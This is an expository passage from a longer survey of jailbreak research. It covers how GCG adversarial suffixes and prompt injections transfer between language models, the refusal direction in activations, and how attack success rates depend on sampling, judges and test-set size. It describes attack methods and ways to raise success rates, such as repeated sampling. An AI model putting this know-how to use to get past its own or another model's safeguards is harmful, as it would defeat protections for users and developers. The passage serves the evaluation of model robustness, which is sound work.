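Transfer also depends on the target class. When Weng and colleagues targeted the class that the classifier ranked second, attacks using cross-entropy loss transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 on 77.4% of images, and attacks using logit loss on 83.7%. When they targeted the class ranked last, the rates were 7.0% and 52.4%.

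The target-continuation loss is also a cross-entropy toward a fixed target. An attack on refusal is less demanding than a targeted attack on an image, since any harmful answer counts as success, but more demanding than an untargeted one, since nonsense does not count. It is unclear whether the fading of the gradient as the target becomes likely matters for text. On a model that resists well, GCG often fails to make the target likely, so the gradient does not fade. On a model that is easy to attack, the loss could stop distinguishing between suffixes that barely work and suffixes that work by a comfortable margin.

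### Suffixes from Vicuna

In 2023 Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, and tried them on commercial chatbots. A single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29.1% of those to GPT-4. When they counted a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4, 66.0% for PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude 2. They suggested that the suffixes did well against GPT models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses.

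Many readers took this to mean that such suffixes work on almost any model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that belief on 13 open models. They took three groups of source models from the earlier work, optimised three suffixes on each group with GCG, and tried them on 25 varied requests. Their way of measuring differed in several respects:

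| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving models | Mainly commercial chatbots | 13 open models, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for comparison |
| Judge | A search for refusal phrases | Llama-Guard, a model that classifies harmful text |
| Suffixes | Best figures count any of several | Average over three |
| Figure reported | Attack success rate | Increase over the same request without a suffix |

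The average increase was zero for Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Meade and colleagues counted any decrease as zero, so decreases can't have cancelled out increases in these averages. But the test used only 25 requests, so a suffix that never worked in it could still have a true success rate of up to about 11%. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B, while transfer sometimes failed on models without much safety training, such as OpenChat 7B.

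The two sets of results are consistent. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find a transferable suffix for the resistant models, not that none exists.

All three models with an average of zero had gone through preference optimisation, a kind of training in which developers reward the better of several responses. Six of the 13 models had this training, and attacks generally transferred poorly to them. These six come from only three developers, so something else the developers did might explain the difference. Meade and colleagues made a better comparison possible by training the base version of Llama 2 on responses from its chat version. This copy gave harmful responses to only 0.2% of plainly worded requests, averaged over five test sets, but it did not acquire the original's resistance to suffixes.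 In direct attacks, GCG broke the copy within the first few steps, whereas it took much longer to break the original chat model and succeeded less often.

Transfer between requests was much more reliable. For four models trained only on example responses, a suffix optimised on 25 requests worked better on 25 new requests from the same collection than on the original 25. It also worked on requests from other collections, including hate speech requests that had no counterpart among the original 25.

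### How much weak search explains

Meade and colleagues also optimised suffixes on the six preference-trained models and tried them on the others. They found no consistent transfer, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But many of these suffixes also failed on their own source model, so their failure on other models is not evidence about transfer. On Llama 2 13B, the average gain over three suffixes was 4 percentage points, or about three extra harmful responses in 75 attempts. Two of the three suffixes produced none after 24 hours of optimisation.

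Meade and colleagues concluded that these models are extremely hard to break, even with a direct attack. Later results suggest that, at least for Llama 2, the attack more likely failed because it was weak. Beyer and colleagues broke Llama 2 on 91% of requests with GCG. Their task was easier, because they optimised a separate suffix for each request and counted a success if any prompt tried during optimisation worked. Meade and colleagues needed one suffix to work on 25 requests, and they kept the suffix with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun showed that this selection rule discards many suffixes that work.

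Suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on Vicuna but did nothing to Llama 2, Gemma or Starling. Weak search can't explain these failures in the same way, since GCG breaks Vicuna within a few steps. The attack may have stopped too soon. Meade and colleagues ended each run once its loss fell below a threshold, much as early evaluations of targeted attacks on images ended after a few steps. A longer run might have found suffixes that worked on more models, but we can't tell from these experiments how much it would have helped. Differences in safety training between the models may matter more.

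### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues looked inside the models for an explanation. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. Researchers found in 2024 that the difference between the average activations for harmful and for harmless prompts gives a direction connected with refusal:

$$v = \text{mean}(a_{\text{harmful}}) - \text{mean}(a_{\text{harmless}})$$

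Subtracting this refusal direction from a model's activations makes it refuse less. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Ball and colleagues used it to define three measurements, where $a$ stands for the activations after the plain request and $a'$ for those after the request with a suffix:

- Refusal connectivity, $a \cdot v$, is how strongly the plain request points along the refusal direction.
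- Suffix push, $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$, is how far the suffix moves the activations back along that direction.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to it.

Suppose the activations were two numbers and the refusal direction were (1, 0). If a request gave (4, 1) and a suffix changed this to (1, 5), the connectivity would be 4, the push 3 and the orthogonal shift 4.

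For each of four open models, the researchers generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They then fitted a statistical model with all three measurements to estimate how each was related to success. The coefficients in the table are for an increase of one standard deviation. A coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 3 when the other measurements are at their averages, and one of 3.61 multiplies them by about 37.

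| Receiving model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

A larger push is associated with more transfer between requests on all four models. Requests that point more strongly along the refusal direction are harder to attack successfully on three of the four models. The orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, and its sign differs between models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounts for less than 5% of the variation in success.

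The push is less useful for predicting transfer than these coefficients might suggest. To calculate it, an evaluator has to run the receiving model on the request with the suffix attached, and could almost as easily read the response to see whether the attack worked. A model that is about to comply would probably also show a weaker internal signal of refusal, so the push and the attack's success may partly measure the same event. When Ball and colleagues used their measurements to guide rewording and suffix searches, success rates changed in the expected direction but only modestly.

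The study tested transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Suffixes from Llama, the more resistant model, worked on Qwen more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama. Push and connectivity had effects in the same direction for transfer from Llama to Qwen as within Qwen. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama that the analysis found no significant effects. This asymmetry fits the formula for images, in which the receiving model's own vulnerability limits how well any transferred attack can work.

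### Similar models fail on similar prompts

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested transfer between 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. This gave 380 pairs of source and receiving model. Each model answered the same 10,329 prompts ten times. The prompts were made by applying 33 known attack strategies to 313 harmful requests. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was. A prompt's strength on the source model is the average score of its ten responses. It succeeds on the receiving model if at least one of that model's responses scores 0.5 or more.

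To measure how similar two models are, they ran 10,000 harmless instructions through both. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others whose activations were closest in each model. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in either. If the models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. Because all the instructions are harmless, safety training should have little direct influence on the score.

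They then tested how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the receiving model. It was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models, but for less similar pairs it was good for some and poor for others. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The study offers limited evidence about loss-based attacks, because most of its comparison uses a fixed benchmark of prompts that were not optimised on the source model. This comparison shows that similar models tend to fail on the same prompts, not that an optimised suffix will transfer. The 380 pairs are also not independent, because the researchers averaged both directions of each pair and the same 20 models appear throughout. Similar models also often share a developer and training data, either of which might explain the shared failures. The researchers' second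 experiment addresses this last concern. Training a source model to imitate another model's harmless answers made the two more similar and improved transfer, including that of optimised suffixes.

That result supports the guess by Zou and colleagues that Vicuna's suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. It also helps explain the failures between the two sizes of Llama 2. Angell and colleagues found that transfer depends on how well a suffix works on its source model as well as on how similar the two models are, and most of the suffixes from Llama 2 13B didn't work on that model.

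### Injected instructions and newer models

The most recent figures are for a related attack, prompt injection. Hofer and colleagues optimised injections with GCG on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. They measured whether agents obeyed instructions hidden in what they read, not whether models refused harmful requests. They used only task pairs for which at least one injection had worked on Qwen3-4B, so the failures on other models are not mainly due to injections that never worked in the first place. The table gives the success rates for injections optimised on one task and for those optimised on many tasks at once.

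| Receiving model | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

Injections transferred within the Qwen family kept between about a third and three quarters of their success, even on a model nearly sixty times the size. They almost stopped working on models outside the family. Hofer and colleagues take this to mean that GCG's injections are largely specific to a model family.

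The effects of resemblance between models and robustness of the target are hard to separate, because the models outside the family are also harder to attack directly. The many-task version of TAP, an attack in which another model writes the injected text, succeeded in 4.7% of attempts when run directly on GPT-5, while injections transferred from open models succeeded in under 1% of attempts in the same set of tests. But the direct attack broke 30% of the task pairs at least once in four tries. The low transfer rates therefore reflected some real resistance in GPT-5 and also missed a large part of its weakness. The kind of attack differs as well as the model under attack, since TAP searches for fluent text and GCG searches for strings of tokens.

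There is less evidence on whether attacks on refusal transfer. Wu and colleagues' attack had a 10% success rate on GPT-5.4, which is newer than the models above, so inputs optimised on other models can still obtain harmful answers. Their search scores full responses, which may produce inputs that transfer better than a suffix optimised for one opening.

### Transfer without the discrete search

Discrete tokens make the search difficult, but they don't seem to fully explain poor transfer, because attacks on image inputs also failed to transfer. Direct attacks through the pixels succeeded every time in Carlini and colleagues' 2023 experiments, but Angell and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues titled *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks between Vision-Language Models*.

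Using a continuous input therefore makes it easy to find an attack on the source model, but doesn't make that attack transfer reliably to other models. Untargeted attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, transfer easily. Much of the difference may come from the attack's goal. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds if the label changes to any other label, whereas an attack on a chatbot has to produce a long, coherent answer of a particular kind. In this respect, attacks on refusal resemble targeted attacks, which also transfer poorly between classifiers.

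### Reading a failed transfer

An attack that transfers to a model sets an upper bound on that model's refusal robustness, as any successful attack does. If a suffix optimized on another model works where a direct search found nothing, the direct attack was weak because of its search or its loss.

An attack can fail to transfer for reasons other than robust refusal. The input may not have worked on the source model, which an evaluator can check by measuring and reporting the success rate there. The receiving model may also be too different from the source. Trying several unrelated sources reduces this risk, and training a source to imitate the receiving model reduces it further. Some risk remains because two vulnerable models can have separate weaknesses, as the linear and quadratic classifiers with their two special pixels do. Llama 2 is the clearest example for refusal. The transferred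 suffixes that Meade and colleagues tried did not raise the success rate on the 7B model, but direct attacks by others succeeded against Llama 2 on most requests.

Ranking models by transfer rate can confuse robustness with dissimilarity to the source model. If adversarial suffixes optimized on Vicuna work on one model but not another, the second may refuse more reliably or may resemble Vicuna less. An evaluator who used only those suffixes would rate a model trained, like Vicuna, on ChatGPT's responses as less robust than an equally vulnerable model with different training data.

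Failed transfer is better evidence about a narrower threat, an attacker who has a particular source model and method and cannot test inputs on the receiving model. That attacker faces a real obstacle with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, where transfer rates are low. With a commercial chatbot, however, the obstacle may not be the model's refusal. Meade and colleagues gave little weight to their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI might have patched the models against known suffixes or placed filters around them that outsiders can't see.

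## Measuring how often a model refuses

Evaluators usually record an attack as a single success or failure on each request. But chatbots normally sample tokens at random, so the same input can lead to a refusal in one conversation and a harmful answer in the next. The attack success rate therefore depends on how many responses the evaluator collects for each request and how the judge classifies them.

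### One input, three measures

Fix an input and the model's settings, and let $q$ be the probability that a single response is harmful. For a judge that makes no mistakes, this is the expected score that some attacks maximise. Evaluators look at it in three ways:

- They take the greedy response and record whether it is harmful. This is roughly the model's most likely response, although choosing the likeliest token at each step doesn't always produce the likeliest text.
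- They draw many responses at random and report the share that is harmful, which estimates $q$.
- They draw $N$ responses and record whether at least one is harmful. If the draws are independent, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

Suppose $q$ is 1%. The greedy response will normally be harmless, and about 1% of a large number of sampled responses will be harmful. But the chance of at least one harmful response is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, in 100 samples and over 99% in 500.

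The average suits a developer who wants to know how much harm ordinary use will cause. If it is 1%, a million requests would produce about 10,000 harmful responses. The worst of many samples is more relevant to an attacker who can keep asking and recognise a useful answer. Greedy decoding is convenient because it is repeatable, but Beyer and colleagues object in their critique of safety evaluations that chatbots rarely use it and that repeating a greedy test gives no new information.

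Replacing one greedy response with one random response makes little difference to the measured attack success rate. Beyer and colleagues (2025) found average rates of 16.4% for greedy responses and 14.1% for single random ones, which is not a significant difference statistically. The number of responses matters much more. Even 100 harmless responses in a row are compatible with a rate of harmful responses of up to about 3%.

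Chouldechova and colleagues liken mixing these measures to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Recruiting more patients would not make the comparison fair. Likewise, an attack that gets 50 attempts per request will usually look better than one that gets a single attempt, even if each attempt is no more effective.

### Failure rates differ between requests

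The formula applies to one input at a time, and models with the same average failure rate across requests can behave very differently. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on every request, while another always fails on one request in 100 and never on the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 1%. If an evaluator samples 100 responses per request, the first model would fail at least once on about 63% of requests, and the second on 1%.

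Real models fall in between. In preliminary tests without an attack, Beyer and colleagues sampled up to 1,000 responses to each of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful response at temperature 1, which means drawing tokens with the model's own probabilities.

| Model | 1 response | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
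| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper alignment | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

If every request to Llama 3.1 had a 12% failure rate, ten responses per request would have produced at least one failure on 72% of requests. The actual figure was 31%, so the failures must be concentrated on some requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict the results of larger tests. They assume that the failure rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $A_n$ is the attack success rate with $n$ attempts per request, the rate with a larger number $N$ is approximately

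$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The evaluator estimates $\alpha$ from the first $n$ attempts. A small $\alpha$ means that the success rate climbs slowly, which happens when many requests have failure rates close to zero. For example, if 100 attempts succeed on 60% of requests and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the formula predicts about 80% for 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the results for 1,000, with an average error of less than 2 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

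They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

The beta model assumes that a language model will eventually comply with every request, so it can't show that one would never comply. The judge also gives a new verdict on each attempt, so the prediction includes the judge's accumulated mistakes.

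### Spending compute on responses

The main experiments in the 2025 sampling study tested whether an attacker should use compute to improve the prompt or to draw more responses. Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks, including GCG, PAIR and the version of GCG that uses the expected score, on the four models in the table above. They saved the prompt from every step, drew many random responses to each one, and scored every response from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge. They could then calculate how any mixture of optimisation and sampling would have performed, and they compared these mixtures with the usual practice of optimising to the end and taking one greedy response.

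One step of GCG on Llama 3.1 takes about as much compute as generating 92 responses of 256 tokens each, so 50 extra responses use about half the compute of a step. Adding samples raised the attack success rate by up to 37 points for the same total compute. An attack with sampling needed as little as a hundredth of the compute to match the success rate of the usual practice. Sampling at the end of the run worked about as well as sampling at intervals during it.

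Sampling also changed how the models compared. The table shows attack success rates for one and for 50 responses per request. The researchers matched the compute to the size of each model, so the figures differ from those for full GCG runs.

| Model | GCG: 1 response | GCG: 50 responses | Expected-score GCG: 1 response | Expected-score GCG: 50 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 37% | 84% |
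| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper alignment | 6% | 37% | 12% | 54% |

The paper highlights the reversal under GCG, where Gemma looks more robust than Llama 3.1 with one response and less robust with 50. With 100 requests, either gap could be due to chance. The expected-score attack gives more convincing results, because the two models tie with one response and are 16 points apart with 50. The effect is even larger for the two defended models. Under GCG, both seem to refuse almost everything with one response, but with 50 the deeper-aligned Llama 2 fails three times as often as Llama 3 with circuit breakers.

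### Fewer refusals or worse answers

An attack can make a harmful response more likely by reducing refusals or by making the other responses more harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{no refusal}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no refusal})$$

In the sampling study, most responses fell into three clusters: refusals, with scores below 0.1; compliant but incomplete or irrelevant answers, at about 0.3 to 0.5; and harmful answers, above 0.5. GCG mainly reduced the number of refusals and, on most models, did not make the other answers more harmful. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR improved consistently over successive prompts. The later prompts of AutoDAN and BEAST were mostly no better than their first ones. Much of the success of such attacks may come from repeated attempts.

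Suppose that during a GCG run the target-continuation loss falls and non-refusals rise from 10% to 40% of responses, while 30% of non-refusals are harmful throughout. The probability of a harmful response rises from 3% to 12%. The model has become less safe on this input, but only because it refuses less often. An evaluator who treats the loss as a measure of harm would wrongly conclude that the answers themselves had become more dangerous.

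The loss can also fall while the model stays just as safe, as happened on the models defended with Snare. Conversely, some of the most harmful responses in the sampling study appeared early in the optimisation. An evaluator can check for these problems by sampling responses at several points in a run and plotting the refusal rate and the share of non-refusals that are harmful alongside the loss.

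Human ratings give some support to the finding on harmfulness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models, and the ratings did not clearly rise as the attacks progressed. But the raters saw only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, which excludes most refusals, so the ratings can't show whether the attacks reduced refusals.

### Responses that are hard to classify

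Three kinds of response are especially hard to classify as refusals or answers: a useless answer that contains no refusal, a refusal followed by an answer, and a partial answer. Whether each one counts as a successful attack depends on the judge.

The simplest judge is a keyword search, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A more demanding method gives a language model a written rubric. Under the StrongREJECT rubric, the model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and ratings $s$ and $c$, the score is

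$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

Evaluators usually count a score above 0.5 as a success. A response with no relevant content counts as a refusal. Warnings and disclaimers should not normally lower the score.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* used human raters, who sorted responses into five levels: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations, and full compliance. The last three count as harmful, even if the instructions in the response would not work.

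| Response | Keyword search | StrongREJECT rubric | Human scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless answer, no refusal | Success | Not a success | Normally harmless |
| Refusal, then a full answer | Not a success | Depends on whether the judge marks it as a refusal | Probably harmful |
| Partial answer | Success | Success only if the two ratings add up to at least 7 | Harmful |

A keyword search therefore misclassifies the first two cases. The rubric handles useless answers well, but if the judge marks an opening refusal, the response scores zero however much help follows. A partial answer with middling ratings of 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5, so the rubric doesn't count it as harmful, although a human rater would.

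A trained classifier has no written rule, so evaluators have to test it to learn which responses it catches. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared one with a keyword search and with a model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric. The researchers ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 requests. One attack, which translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword search, 62.7% by the classifier and 2.7% by the rubric. When the researchers read 50 responses that a scoring model had picked out for Vicuna, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. The classifier was stricter than the rubric on an attack that wraps the request in science fiction, with a success rate of 0% compared with the rubric's 37.3%.

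According to Rando and colleagues, many judges still count any response that isn't a refusal as a success. An attack success rate from such a judge measures how often the model doesn't refuse, which is legitimate if the evaluator labels it that way.

### How often judges are wrong

Even judges built to detect harm give different results. For their critique, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and scored all 5,269,564 responses with two widely used judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT defines success more strictly and gave consistently lower success rates. Because the gap varied, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, switching judges could change which model looks safer. The researchers had no human labels for these responses, so they could not tell which judge was more accurate.

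In a smaller example, an automated judge's mistakes changed the conclusion. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed a 2024 comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By their reading of the published chart, the judge gave o1 a safe response rate of 87.5% and Claude 78.9%, a statistically significant difference ($p \approx 0.004$). After people checked the responses, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant ($p \approx 0.38$). The judge made more mistakes on Claude's responses than on o1's.

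*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four other judges on 2,746 of the rated responses, half of which people had rated harmful and half harmless. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Changing the score at which a judge counts a response as harmful did not solve the problem. Combining judges did not solve it either, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

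These judges' error rate of about half applies to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, not to all responses. The test therefore leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise and includes many responses that had already fooled one judge. But an attack success rate is made up of flagged responses. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps this percentage with its complement). In the 2025 sampling study, two people checked 400 flagged responses and agreed with StrongREJECT on 54% to 59% of them. The share of correct flags evidently depends heavily on the attacks, models and requests that produced the responses.

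### False positives over many attempts

A judge's mistakes accumulate with repeated sampling just as a model's failures do. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability $f$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-f)^K$$

Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge with a 1% error rate. For a model that never gave a harmful response, the measured attack success rate would be 39.5% with 50 attempts per request, compared with 1% with one attempt. If the judge's mistakes cluster on a few confusing requests, the 50-attempt rate will be lower, for the same reason that clustered failures break fewer requests.

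Their own experiment shows that real failures and false positives both increase with the number of responses per request. They sent 50 plainly worded requests to Llama 2 and collected 100 responses to each. In their main benchmark, which used one response per request, the success rate had been 0% according to all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% according to the keyword search, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the rubric. One of the researchers then read responses and estimated the true rate at about 42%. This informal estimate suggests that Llama 2 failed on many requests when asked repeatedly, and that the keyword search counted more than twice as many failures as there were.

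A judge that samples its output adds further noise because it can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten harmful verdicts out of ten. On a small test set, this lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points compared with a single verdict. They attribute the drop to false positives, but a strict rule also discards real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 98% of the time would return ten harmful verdicts in a row only 82% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to zero stopped its verdicts from varying, but it doesn't correct mistaken ones.

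*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends reducing this problem by collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first, since the judge is less likely to be wrong about all of them. Evaluators can also have people check a sample of the flagged responses and use the results to correct the success rate. In the sampling study, Beyer and colleagues estimated that such a correction would lower GCG's success on Llama 3.1 with 50 responses only from 65% to 62%, because most broken requests had several flagged responses. The 62% may be too high, because the calculation doesn't allow for the judge wrongly flagging several responses to the same request. The corrected figures for single responses also imply that about 80% of flags were correct, but the human check found only 59%.

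### Small test sets

Suppose an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests. The measured rate is 50%, but another 150 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. The standard deviation of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{150}} \approx 0.041$$

Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Halving its width would take about four times as many requests. If two models were tested on separate sets of 150 requests, their results would need to differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Many published evaluations use fewer requests, some only 40 or 50.

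Sampling more responses per request doesn't solve this. An evaluator who samples 100 responses to each of 50 requests has 5,000 responses but still knows little about how the model would treat a new request. Testing both models on the same requests helps more, because the evaluator can compare them request by request, and differences in the requests' difficulty cancel out.

A confidence interval also doesn't account for errors that affect all the data in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags a fifth of one model's harmless responses, testing more requests will narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

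### What to report

Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if they know how the evaluator obtained it. The critique by Beyer and colleagues and the checklist by Nguyen and colleagues largely agree on what to include:

- The loss and, if it uses a target continuation, the target and how the evaluator chose it for each model.
- The search effort, including the number of steps, the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping. Results at several levels of effort are better than one. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the numbers of searches and responses for two attacks on Vicuna, a 32-point lead for one became a 50-point lead for the other.
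- The number of responses per request and the decoding settings, along with whether the figure describes the greedy response, the average or the worst of many. The evaluator should also give the plainly worded requests the same number of tries, to show how many would have failed without the attack.
- The judge, its instructions and its threshold for success, and whether it also guided the search. Beyer and colleagues suggest using more than one judge and having people check about 100 responses for any new attack or defence.
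- The number of requests, how the evaluator selected them, and a confidence interval.
- The refusal rate on harmless requests, under the same settings.

The chat template, system prompt and numerical precision belong in the report too, since they can change the result by many points.

A full statement of the result can be short, and with a description of the attack and the judge, it is far more informative than the success rate alone. Here is an invented example: "With 50 random responses per request, the attack got the model to comply with 62 of 150 requests (41%, with an interval of 33% to 50%). Without the attack, the model complied with 18 in the same number of responses per request. People confirmed 80 of 100 flagged responses, and the model refused 6 of 250 harmless requests."

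### Progress with imperfect measures

Beyer and colleagues also set out the case against their own position, arguing that a field can advance with flawed measurements. Researchers have greatly improved image generators while using metrics that often disagree with human perception, and improvements to image classifiers developed on one dataset often hold up on another. Small test sets make experiments quicker and affordable for more people, and a large enough effect shows up even with 50 requests. Judges are also improving, and no other method can handle millions of responses.

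The reply is convincing for large effects, such as GCG's lead over the relaxation attacks on Vicuna, because no plausible judge error would reverse them. It is less convincing for gaps of 10 or 20 points, which are common in comparisons of defences. A flawed measure still ranks models correctly if its errors are about the same for all of them, but judges' errors vary by model and by attack.

Rando and colleagues consider the related claim that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of average failures but see little improvement in the worst case. Both can hold because an attacker can try the same input many times. If a developer reduces the probability of a harmful response to some input from 10% to 1%, ordinary users will see a tenth as many harmful responses. An attacker who wants a 90% chance of obtaining one will need about 230 attempts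 instead of 22, but a short program can easily make that many.
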